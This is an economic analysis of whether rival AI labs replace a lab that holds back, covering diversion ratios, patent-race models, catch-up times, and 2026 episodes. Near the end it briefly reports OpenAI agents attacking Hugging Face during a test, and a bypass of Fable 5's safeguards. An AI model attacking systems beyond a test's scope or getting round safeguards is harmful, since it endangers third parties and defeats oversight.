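Researchers can measure diversion by following customers after a price change. This is hard for closed AI models because their prices rarely change. In a typical week, prices changed for about 1 percent of closed-model use on OpenRouter, compared with about 10 percent for open models. Researchers can also see what customers buy after a product disappears, or ask them for their second choice. *Diversion and the Use of Second-Choice Data* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2022) gives the example of asking people what they would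 have bought instead of a Toyota Camry.

These methods can give different answers because a small price rise drives away the customers who care most about price, while a removal forces everyone to choose again. In an earlier version of their paper, Conlon and Mortimer note that the right measure depends on whether policymakers are worried about small price increases or discontinued products. The two give the same result under one common model of demand, according to *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024), but that model may not suit AI. In *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, users who get little value from AI move to cheap open models while those who get a lot stay with premium ones. In that case, if a premium lab raised its price slightly, the customers it lost would mostly go to open models, but if it closed, many of its customers would probably go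 to other premium labs.

Where customers go also depends on why they leave. If a lab tightens its safeguards, the customers who leave are likely to be the ones the safeguards blocked, and they will look for a developer with looser rules. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI assistants and found that content policy was the top reason for choosing xAI's Grok, though only 26 Grok users answered. Tightening safeguards could therefore send departing customers mainly to the least careful rival, even if few of the lab's other customers would go there.

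### An example with 100 users

Suppose a lab withdraws its newest model, which has 100 users. All the numbers here are invented.

| Where users go | If the lab withdraws one model | If the lab closes |
|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 40 | 50 |
| Rival B | 24 | 30 |
| The lab's older model | 20 | – |
| No AI at all | 16 | 20 |

When the lab withdraws only the newest model, the diversion ratios are 40 percent to rival A, 24 percent to rival B and 20 percent to the lab's own older model, so the replacement rate from rivals is 64 percent. If the lab closes, the 20 people who would have used the older model have to choose again. The last column is based on the assumption that they divide in the same proportions as everyone else, which raises the replacement rate to 80 percent. But they might be especially attached to the lab's models, and more of them might give up.

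The rate also depends on whether one counts people or tokens. If the 20 people who stop using AI had each used a tenth as many tokens as each of the others, rivals would gain 80 percent of the users but about 98 percent of the tokens.

Diversion ratios are also the weights for averaging the rivals' risk. Suppose each of the closed lab's users did 50 units of harm a year and each of rival A's users does 40. Total harm rises if each of the 30 people who move to B does more than 100 units a year.

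### What new releases show

Economists have looked at what happened to existing models when a new one came out. Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would give a model to randomly chosen customers and withhold it from others.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 to study three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell sharply, while use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use as it grew. He found no clear losses after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro either, although Google at first offered only a free version with limits on use. Claude still had more use than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though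 the Google model beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a coding test, 72.9 percent to 60.4 percent, and cost less than half as much per token sent.

Fradkin's later, larger study with Demirer and colleagues replaced this one and found similar patterns. Claude 4 Sonnet also drew use mainly from the previous Claude model. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released in August 2025, gained a very large share of use on OpenRouter within a week, yet use of the other leading models continued on trend. On Microsoft's cloud, the share of companies using the two most popular older models dropped steeply after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But Microsoft offered few widely used models from other developers then, so the drop is weak evidence about switching between labs.

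If a release adds to total use, the replacement rate for that use is below 100 percent. For example, if a new model handles 100 requests, of which 30 would otherwise have gone to rivals and 70 would not have been made, the replacement rate is 30 percent. The Claude releases are different because, without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of its users would probably have stayed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic would then have lost little use, leaving little for rivals to replace.

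These studies could easily understate replacement. Use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. In a market growing that fast, a new model can win customers who would otherwise have gone to its rivals, even if the rivals' existing use doesn't fall. This may have happened in the larger study, where use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one of DeepSeek's models levelled off as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users. Someone who starts using Gemini through OpenRouter may also have been using it directly through Google before, and their use would look like new demand.

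Price also affects whether users switch. Grok Code Fast 1 was free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool, so if it had never come out, some of its users might have done without AI rather than pay for a rival. Users might come to rely on it, though, so if xAI withdrew it a year after release, more of them would probably pay for another model. Rivals would therefore replace a larger share of a model's use if it were withdrawn than if it had never come out.

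### How easily customers can switch

Easy switching raises the replacement rate, because a customer who can move to a rival in an hour has little reason to give up AI. Many customers already use a second model. Fradkin found that users of two popular coding tools sent requests to a mix of models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months.

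Customers who try a second model don't always come to rely on it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and found that four in five had tried another assistant, but only 43 percent used different ones for different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies buying AI through Microsoft used a single model in any given month, and that most of the rest still sent more than 90 percent of their requests to one model.

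Some customers stay because a model has become familiar. A Gemini user interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) said he could spend a whole day teaching Claude about his interests, but it would be too annoying. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the movement to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, argues that habits built around one model may not carry over to another that does the same job.

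If switching takes a day's work, that is enough to stop someone switching while his favourite model is available, but probably not enough to make him give up AI if the model disappears. So customers who rarely switch today might still move to another model after a closure. The release studies are weak evidence about what would happen if a lab shut down, because customers in them could usually keep their old model.

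In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied customers who had to replace a model. Developers regularly retire old models, and software that still calls them stops working. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of 2,236 changes that named the new model, 8 percent moved to a different company, 16 percent added a second company alongside the first, and about 70 percent stayed with the same company.

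This is diversion after a removal, but the company usually offered a newer model to move to, so it resembles the withdrawal of one model in the example. It shows how strongly customers prefer to stay with a developer, but little about where they would go if the developer closed. The data also leave out anyone who abandoned a project when its model stopped working, because Kim could find only people who made a change.

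Kim's data are more useful on timing. Simple applications needed a median of six new lines of code to change models, while those built on a model the customer had trained further needed nearly 700. About 82 percent of the changes came after the old model had shut down. Of those, 9 percent came within a week of the shutdown, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months. Some of the projects probably weren't in active use, so businesses that depend on AI may move faster. But for these applications, the replacement rate would be far lower after a week than after a year, even though the simple ones took little work to switch.

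### What customers say they would do

Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper plan, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. The diversion ratio to rivals is 36 percent among the 39 who would change plans or leave, and 58 percent among the 24 who would leave. The sample is small and came largely from technology forums, and people may not do what they say. In practice, fewer would probably stop using AI tools, because free alternatives exist. The answers also don't show where the 30 who would keep their plan would go if ChatGPT closed.

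Zou's survey shows how much users' choice of a replacement assistant could depend on the task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. For coding, the shares were 39 percent for ChatGPT, 33 percent for Claude and 15 percent for Gemini. If ChatGPT disappeared and its users divided among the other assistants in proportion to these shares, about 61 percent would go to Gemini and 17 percent to Claude. Among its coding users, 54 percent would go to Claude and 25 percent to Gemini.

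Proportional division is only a starting point, because people who chose ChatGPT may have different tastes from people who chose Claude. Trust could also affect which assistant customers switch to. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Some of that gap exists because people who trust Claude are more likely to use it. But if trust also grows with use, as Zou believes, distrust of a rival would slow switching more in the first weeks than later.

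### Replacing sales and replacing progress

All of this concerns a lab's sales. A lab may also build a model more capable than any before it, and rivals could replace the lab's sales without making the same advance.

Suppose the best models of two labs score 55 and 54 on some benchmark, and the first lab closes while training a model that would have scored 60. The second lab could take over every customer with its existing model, so the replacement rate for sales would be 100 percent. But if it still released its next model on the planned date, none of the lost progress would be replaced before then. Sales are easier to replace because, as the OpenRouter data showed, most requests don't need the best model.

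Serving the extra customers could slow a rival's research. Suppose a rival uses half of its 100 units of computing for research, and the new customers need 20 units. Unless it can get more chips or rent the capacity that the closed lab gave up, its research computing falls from 50 units to 30. Over several years, revenue from the new customers could pay for larger training runs, but while memory makers are sold out, the rival would have the money long before it could get the chips. It might also choose to speed up or slow down, depending on how much it cares about being first.

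A company that says its customers would go to a competitor has given a reason to keep selling its existing models. To justify training a more capable one, it also has to show that a rival would soon build something similar. The first claim matters most for harms that grow with use, and the second for dangers that begin when a model gains a new ability.

The two are harder to separate over time, because a lab that stopped training new models would gradually lose its customers. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of all use, up from 30 percent in September, and none of them had existed in February. Some customers are slower to leave, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had substantial use after Claude 4 Sonnet came out. But the lab could lose much of its business within a year. Rivals might have built the newer models its customers moved to on the same schedule,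 so even if the lab lost all its sales, that wouldn't show that rivals had sped up to fill the gap.

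## When arriving first matters more than quantity

AI capabilities don't add up the way barrels of oil do. If two labs each train a model that can break into computer networks, the world has the same dangerous ability as if only one had. After one lab develops a capability, other labs copy it, improve on it and publish part of the method. When a danger begins with a new ability, who develops it first and when matter more than how much rivals produce.

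Economists have studied similar contests as patent races, in which companies compete to be first with an invention. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz point out that the winner may collect the whole reward and the losers nothing, while society gains only from having the invention earlier than it otherwise would. The same applies to harm. If a lab builds a dangerous model in March that a rival would have built in June, it has added three months of danger (the replacement delay), however much money it made.

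### A race between three labs

Suppose three labs are trying to reach the same milestone, and each has a success rate of 0.5 a year. A lab working alone would need two years on average, with about a 4 percent chance of succeeding in any given month. If the labs work independently, as Loury (1979) also assumed in *Market Structure and Innovation*, their rates add up to 1.5 a year, so the first success comes after 1/1.5 years, or 8 months, on average.

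If one lab leaves and the others carry on as before, the combined rate drops to 1 and the average wait rises to 12 months. If the others take on half of the missing lab's effort, the rate is 1.25 and the wait is 9.6 months. The replacement delay is therefore 4 months in the first case and 1.6 months in the second. In general, with a combined rate of Λ, a departing lab's rate of h, and a share s of its effort that rivals take on:

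delay = 1 / (Λ − (1 − s) × h) − 1 / Λ

The average delay of 4 months combines two very different outcomes. In two races out of three, another lab would have arrived first anyway, so the exit changes nothing. In the third, the departing lab would have won, and its exit delays the arrival by 12 months on average.

A replacement rate has to be calculated for a specific date. A lab that withdraws gives up its chance of being first by that date, which is a third of the chance that any of the three labs succeeds by then. The replacement rate is the share of that lost chance that the other two labs make up.

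| Time after the exit | Chance that someone has succeeded: three labs | Two labs, no extra effort | Two labs, half the effort taken on | Replacement rate, no extra effort | Replacement rate, half taken on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 39% | 46% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 years | 95% | 86% | 92% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 years | 99.9% | 99% | 99.8% | 98% | nearly 100% |

A critic who checks after six months could say that rivals replaced a quarter of the lab's contribution, while a defender who checks after five years could say they replaced all of it. In any single race, the replacement rate is either zero or 100 percent. If the lab would have succeeded after 4 months and its nearest rival succeeds after 14, the rate is zero at six months and 100 percent at two years.

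The "no extra effort" column also shows how much this case differs from oil, where leakage counts only the extra barrels. In this column, rivals do nothing extra, but the replacement rate still climbs towards 100 percent because they were already working on the same thing. A lab can therefore be right that others will build it even if nobody responds to its departure.

Losing one of two equal labs adds a year to the average wait, while losing one of five adds about five weeks and losing one of ten adds about eight days. This difference is why the online debate about Anthropic centered on how many labs were near the frontier.

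One weakness of the model is its assumption that a lab that has worked for a year is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that most earlier studies shared this assumption. Real labs accumulate code, data and trained staff, so a lab that quits just before finishing, with rivals far behind, causes a much longer delay than the model's average.

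Labs aren't independent, either. If all three are waiting for the same new generation of chips, they will finish at about the same time and losing one will hardly matter. If two of them are waiting for the third to publish a method, losing that lab could delay everyone by years.

### When rivals speed up and when they slow down

The share of the effort that rivals take on was simply assumed above. In Loury's model the companies choose their own effort. Each pays an amount x at the start, which buys a success rate h, and the first to succeed wins a prize worth P. If the rivals' combined rate is a and the interest rate is r, a company's expected profit is:

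P × h / (a + h + r) − x

The fraction is the company's chance of winning, reduced because money that comes later is worth less. When a rival joins, each company is less likely to win and gets less for its money, so if the companies are equal, each spends less. The first success still comes sooner, because the newcomer's effort more than makes up for the others' cuts. When a company leaves, the remaining companies spend more, but not enough to fully make up for the loss.

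Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption. Their companies pay x continuously until somebody wins, plus a fixed cost F at the start:

(P × h − x) / (a + h + r) − F

This reverses the result. A company that slows down loses only time if it has no rivals, but with rivals it may lose the prize. If a rival wins, the company can at least stop spending on the race. So each company works harder when a rival joins and eases off when one leaves.

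We can see how much this matters by removing one of the three labs and solving for what the other two do. We assume that cost rises with the square of the success rate, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the prize in each model is just big enough for three labs to choose a rate of 0.5.

| What the two remaining labs do | Rate of each | Average wait | Share of lost effort replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
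| Take on half the missing effort (assumed) | 0.63 | 9.6 months | 50% |
| Choose effort, paying up front (Loury) | 0.54 | 11.2 months | 15% |
| Carry on as before | 0.50 | 12 months | 0% |
| Choose effort, paying as they go (Lee and Wilde) | 0.44 | 13.8 months | −26% |

Under the last set of assumptions, the world waits longer than it would if the rivals had ignored the exit. The numbers depend on the cost assumption, but their signs come from the two papers. AI labs have both kinds of cost. A long contract for chips resembles Loury's payment, because the lab owes the money whatever its rivals do. Wages and short-term computing rentals resemble Lee and Wilde's, because the lab can cut them when the race is over.

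Sah and Stiglitz give a third answer. In their model, each company can run several projects aimed at the same invention, and companies then compete hard on price. Under these assumptions, the number of companies doesn't affect the total number of projects or the effort put into each. If one company leaves, the others open the projects it would have run, so replacement is 100 percent. Like the studies of early deaths in biology, this model probably fits new training methods better than the largest training runs, which need far more chips.

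Companies in a real race also differ in how far along they are. Even in Loury's model, a company whose success rate is higher than its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate works harder when rivals get stronger, so it slows down if it loses one. The critic of Anthropic made a similar claim about OpenAI after ChatGPT's release.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modeled the race as a dynamic game in which companies plan their spending over time. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, added positions by having two companies each complete two stages. The company that finishes the first stage works harder than the one behind it, and if the follower catches up, both work harder still. Companies compete hardest when they are level, so the loss of one of two level labs could slow the other considerably, while the loss of a distant follower might have almost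 no effect on the leader.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that a follower stays in the race only if it can hope to overtake the leader at some point. Otherwise it drops out, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The leader's exit could therefore bring success sooner, by drawing rivals back in. For example, if a leader with a success rate of 0.6 a year quits, and two labs that had given up competing with it each come back with a rate of 0.4, the combined rate is 0.8. The average wait falls from 20 months to 15, and the rivals have replaced 133 percent of the leader's effort.

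The oil formula cannot give 133 percent or −26 percent, because a closure affects the market only by raising the price, which leads other producers to pump more and buyers to use less. AI labs watch one another and can speed up or slow down in response. The leakage rate can also be negative because rivals lose a lab whose ideas they copied.

### What racing does to caution

The race also affects how carefully labs work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer of them. Whether there is a disaster depends on how careful the winner was.

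"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more teams, and more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. More information can also raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety than a team that knows nothing about the others.

In this model, a lab's exit can reduce the danger even if the AI arrives on the same day, because with fewer teams competing, each is under less pressure to cut corners on safety. Someone who looked only at the date would report 100 percent replacement and conclude that the exit had achieved nothing. The exit could still do harm if the departing team was both the most skilled and the most careful.

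Some evidence from biology suggests that people rush when they race each other. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied researchers who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which also records each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished those structures faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The study shows that competition lowers quality, but researchers can redo a poor protein structure later, so it is little guide to how labs would behave when a mistake could be catastrophic.

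### Discoveries that two teams made at once

The "someone else will build it" argument assumes that a discovery is waiting to be made and that several groups are close to it. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, has collected hundreds of cases in which separate teams made the same scientific discovery at about the same time. He found them by searching for pairs of papers that later authors kept citing together. In these cases we know that a replacement existed and that the delay was short.

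But a collection of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one team made. Those include the cases where nobody else would have filled the gap for ten years. A fair estimate would need a list of all discoveries, whether or not a second team also made them.

Bikard's cases of twin discovery are still useful for comparing what different people and institutions do with the same discovery. That comparison is relevant because a lab's defenders usually claim that the substitute would be worse. The nearest AI equivalent would be two labs that reach the same capability within weeks of each other but have different rules about who may use it.

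Hill and Stein also measured how much teams lose by coming second. In *Scooped!*, they used the protein database to identify teams that were already far along when another team published the same structure first. The scooped teams were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish at all. Their papers received about 20 percent fewer citations, which left them with roughly 45 percent of the combined total, whereas classic race models assume that the loser gets nothing.

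A rival that expects to get almost half of the reward even if it finishes second has little reason to give up when it falls behind, so a replacement is likely to arrive. The rival also has less reason to cut corners. The biologists expected to lose more from being beaten than the data showed, so they may have hurried more than the real rewards justified. AI lab executives could be making the same mistake, but nobody has tested that.

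### How quickly rivals catch up with the leader

There is a fairly good record of which AI models were ahead and when. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

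The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and as a sign of much fiercer competition. But it counts changes in the top model, and often a lab was replacing its own, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Going by Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the top model from September 2024 to June 2026 except for about six weeks, when Google had it.

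The margins behind this apparent dominance were small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty range around each score was more than 10 points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 0.3 points is about a week of progress. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and a slightly different edition of the scores puts Google ahead for two more weeks in early 2026.

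We measure the replacement delay by how long a different lab took to match each leading model. The table shows this for six of OpenAI's leading models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| OpenAI model | Released | First model from another lab to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
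| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

Since the end of 2024, another lab has taken about two to three and a half months to catch up with OpenAI. If its rivals would have reached the same capabilities on the same dates without OpenAI, these gaps are the time it would take to replace one missing lab. With a gap of 84 days, the replacement rate for that level of capability is zero after two months and 100 percent after three.

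The real delay could be longer, because OpenAI's models gave rivals something to imitate and showed rivals' investors what was possible. For example, OpenAI was first to release a model that reasons at length before answering, and other labs followed. The delay could also be shorter, because rivals would have gained OpenAI's customers and some of its chips and staff, and because labs sometimes hold back a finished model until a competitor releases one.

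The delay grows if more labs stop together, for example if every developer of closed models held back and only the developers of open models continued. According to Epoch AI, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate, covering the period since 2023, was three months.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Even that may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train with the public tests in mind. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may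 come from companies that run open models badly for the testers, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

If all American labs stopped, Chinese labs would be next in line. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had been 4 to 14 months behind the best American ones, and 7 months behind on average. The longest gap, 14 months, was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

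By these figures, the claim that others will build it anyway is largely true of a single lab within a few months, but a group of labs acting together could delay it longer, perhaps by half a year to a year. The longer lags are more likely to be underestimates, because Chinese and open developers learn a good deal from the leading American models and would probably have taken longer without them.

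### Whether a lead could become permanent

Frontier AI has so far been a long series of races, whereas a patent can reasonably be modelled as a race for a single prize. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) observes that most economic models assume either that the winner takes everything or that companies innovate only once. It also observes that whether competition encourages innovation depends on the intensity of rivalry, the technology and how innovation proceeds. A lab that loses one race can win the next, and the table of catching-up times suggests that this often happens.

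The winner of each round doesn't get all the commercial rewards, either. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the best model's edge over the others has really shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market, and companies that adapt models to their customers' own data and procedures will make the money. Customers are more concentrated than capability, though, since most of the American users in Zou's survey mainly used ChatGPT while rival models were only weeks or months behind.

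The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that when one lab reaches a capability, others follow. The main argument that this will change is based on AI systems that do AI research. If a lab's best model helped build its next one, being ahead would speed up the lab's own work.

How much a replacement delay matters depends on the speed of progress. If a follower stays exactly two months behind and capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every six months, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. If AI research shortens the doubling time to one month, the leader is four times as capable. The same two-month delay might then be long enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage, such as the ability to break into the follower's systems.

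The delay itself grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. That could happen if the leader kept its methods secret, so that the follower had to repeat its work, or if the leader used its advantage to buy most of the available chips, leaving the follower with fewer. If methods leak as quickly as they do now, the follower could progress as fast as the leader did two months earlier, and the delay would stay the same.

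The economists Gilbert and Newbery argued that a dominant company will invent first to keep challengers out. Reinganum replied in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* that when success is uncertain, the dominant company invests less than its challenger, because the new product would replace one it already profits from. It therefore loses the next race more often, which helps explain why leads in technology often don't last. But this argument assumes that winning one race doesn't give the leader better tools for the next, and that would change if AI systems did AI research.

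The catching-up times show no sign of this so far. They went from 98 days to 84, 103, 56 and then 84. Open models fell slightly further behind, from three months to four, but that is a small change between two estimates that cover different periods. Both measures include only released models, and Epoch AI notes that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. If a lab used a much better model internally for its own research, its lead would be growing without any change in these numbers.

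## What happened when AI developers held back

In 2026 the American government forced one frontier model off the market, the Pentagon replaced one developer with another, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training. Comparing what rivals did before and after each episode gives a rough ex post estimate of replacement.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government applied export controls to the model after learning of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

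Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore go back to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing supplier.

Whether a rival had an equal model on sale depends on the test. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, which is effectively a tie. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, didn't fill any gap in June. OpenAI released it on 26 June to only about 20 organisations because the government had asked for a limited launch, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

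Rivals may already have matched the ability that worried the government. Anthropic tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the reported bypass. If so, the replacement rate for that ability was 100 percent before the suspension began. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, and the result applies only to the technique in the report.

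### Where Fable 5's users went

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the suspension, tracked weekly use of AI models on the marketplace OpenRouter. The table gives its figures for five developers.

| Week | Total use (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Z.ai's share (GLM-5.2) | OpenAI's share | Google's share | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 28.9% |
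| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

According to the post, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. It must have trained the model before anyone knew about the export controls, so the model would have competed with Anthropic anyway.

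GLM-5.2 also grew by far more than Fable 5's absence could explain. Ramp, a payments company that tracks what American businesses spend on AI, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that a month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. If the same was true on OpenRouter in June, Fable 5 would have handled about 0.36 trillion tokens a week. GLM-5.2 was handling about 2.1 trillion by the end of the month, so even if every Fable 5 user had switched to it, they would account for only a sixth of its use. Fable 5 may have been more popular in June, because in July it was expensive and had stricter safeguards that passed more harmless requests to Opus 4.8. But its share would need to have been several times higher to change the conclusion.

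Anthropic's market share fell by 3.1 points measured from the week of the launch, but by only 1.5 points measured from the week before. Use of its models, measured in tokens, fell by 5 percent from the launch week and was still well above its early June level. This suggests that most Fable 5 users moved to another Claude model, so rivals had little to replace. Market shares can't show whether rivals replaced the lost use, because they always add up to 100 percent. If some of Anthropic's customers had stopped using AI, every rival's share would still have risen.

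Data on business spending are no clearer. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* puts the share of businesses paying Anthropic at 42.4 percent in June, up 1.4 points, and the share paying OpenAI at 39.5 percent, down 0.1. There seems to have been no rush to OpenAI, but Ramp counts a business as a customer whether it spends $20 or $20,000, so its figures would not show businesses that moved only part of their work.

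Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on another payments company's card data, appears to show the opposite. Anthropic's share of AI spending rose from 48 percent in June to 68 percent in July, while OpenAI's fell from 50 percent to 30. Customers leaving during the suspension and then returning would produce this pattern. But total AI spending in Slash's data fell by 39 percent between May and June and then doubled in July, and Slash warns that occasional large charges make the figures volatile.

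Any revenue that Anthropic lost was small compared with its growth. Willison relays Financial Times figures that put its annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. OpenAI's revenue rose too, but the newspaper attributed this to the public launch of GPT-5.6 in July, after Fable 5 had returned. That launch also put pressure on Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) describes the extension of free access as a likely response to GPT-5.6's lower price. Comparing May with July would therefore mix the effects of the suspension with those of GPT-5.6.

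### The Pentagon finds another supplier

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon later wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards that far. An official admits in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses.

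On 27 February Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal the same day to effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings. The contract was therefore replaced within a day, but replacing Claude in practice took longer, because it reportedly remained in military use during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February.

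The contract moved quickly partly because the Pentagon already had alternatives. By mid-February it was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on unclassified systems, and all three companies had agreed to lift the restrictions that apply to ordinary users. One of the three had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms, according to the official. The Pentagon was leaving because of safeguards and wanted a supplier with looser ones, which makes a developer that refuses to loosen them especially easy to replace.

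The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised the deal on 2 March, after a public backlash, to explicitly prohibit domestic surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic lost the contract, but its refusal had drawn attention to the terms and so may have made its replacement more restrained. How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI can enforce the prohibitions on classified networks.

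OpenAI took the contract that Anthropic lost, but many consumers moved to Claude. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after Anthropic lost the contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The daily rate of ChatGPT uninstalls also rose 200 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, suggests that OpenAI may have helped its biggest rival by taking the deal.

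An oil producer that closes a field can't expect to gain customers for its other fields, but a lab that sells to the public might gain customers by holding back, which could reduce the cost of doing so. Downloads of a free app bring in little money by themselves, though. In April, Ramp found that more businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4 to 32.3 percent. The dispute is not clearly the cause, because Anthropic had quadrupled its business adoption over the previous year, as VentureBeat (2026) reports, and was already on course to overtake OpenAI.

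### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI paused some training in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

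The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also used resources it had freed for safety work. Its new monitoring systems alone use about 20 percent as much computing as what they monitor. Rivals therefore gained no chips or customers from the pause.

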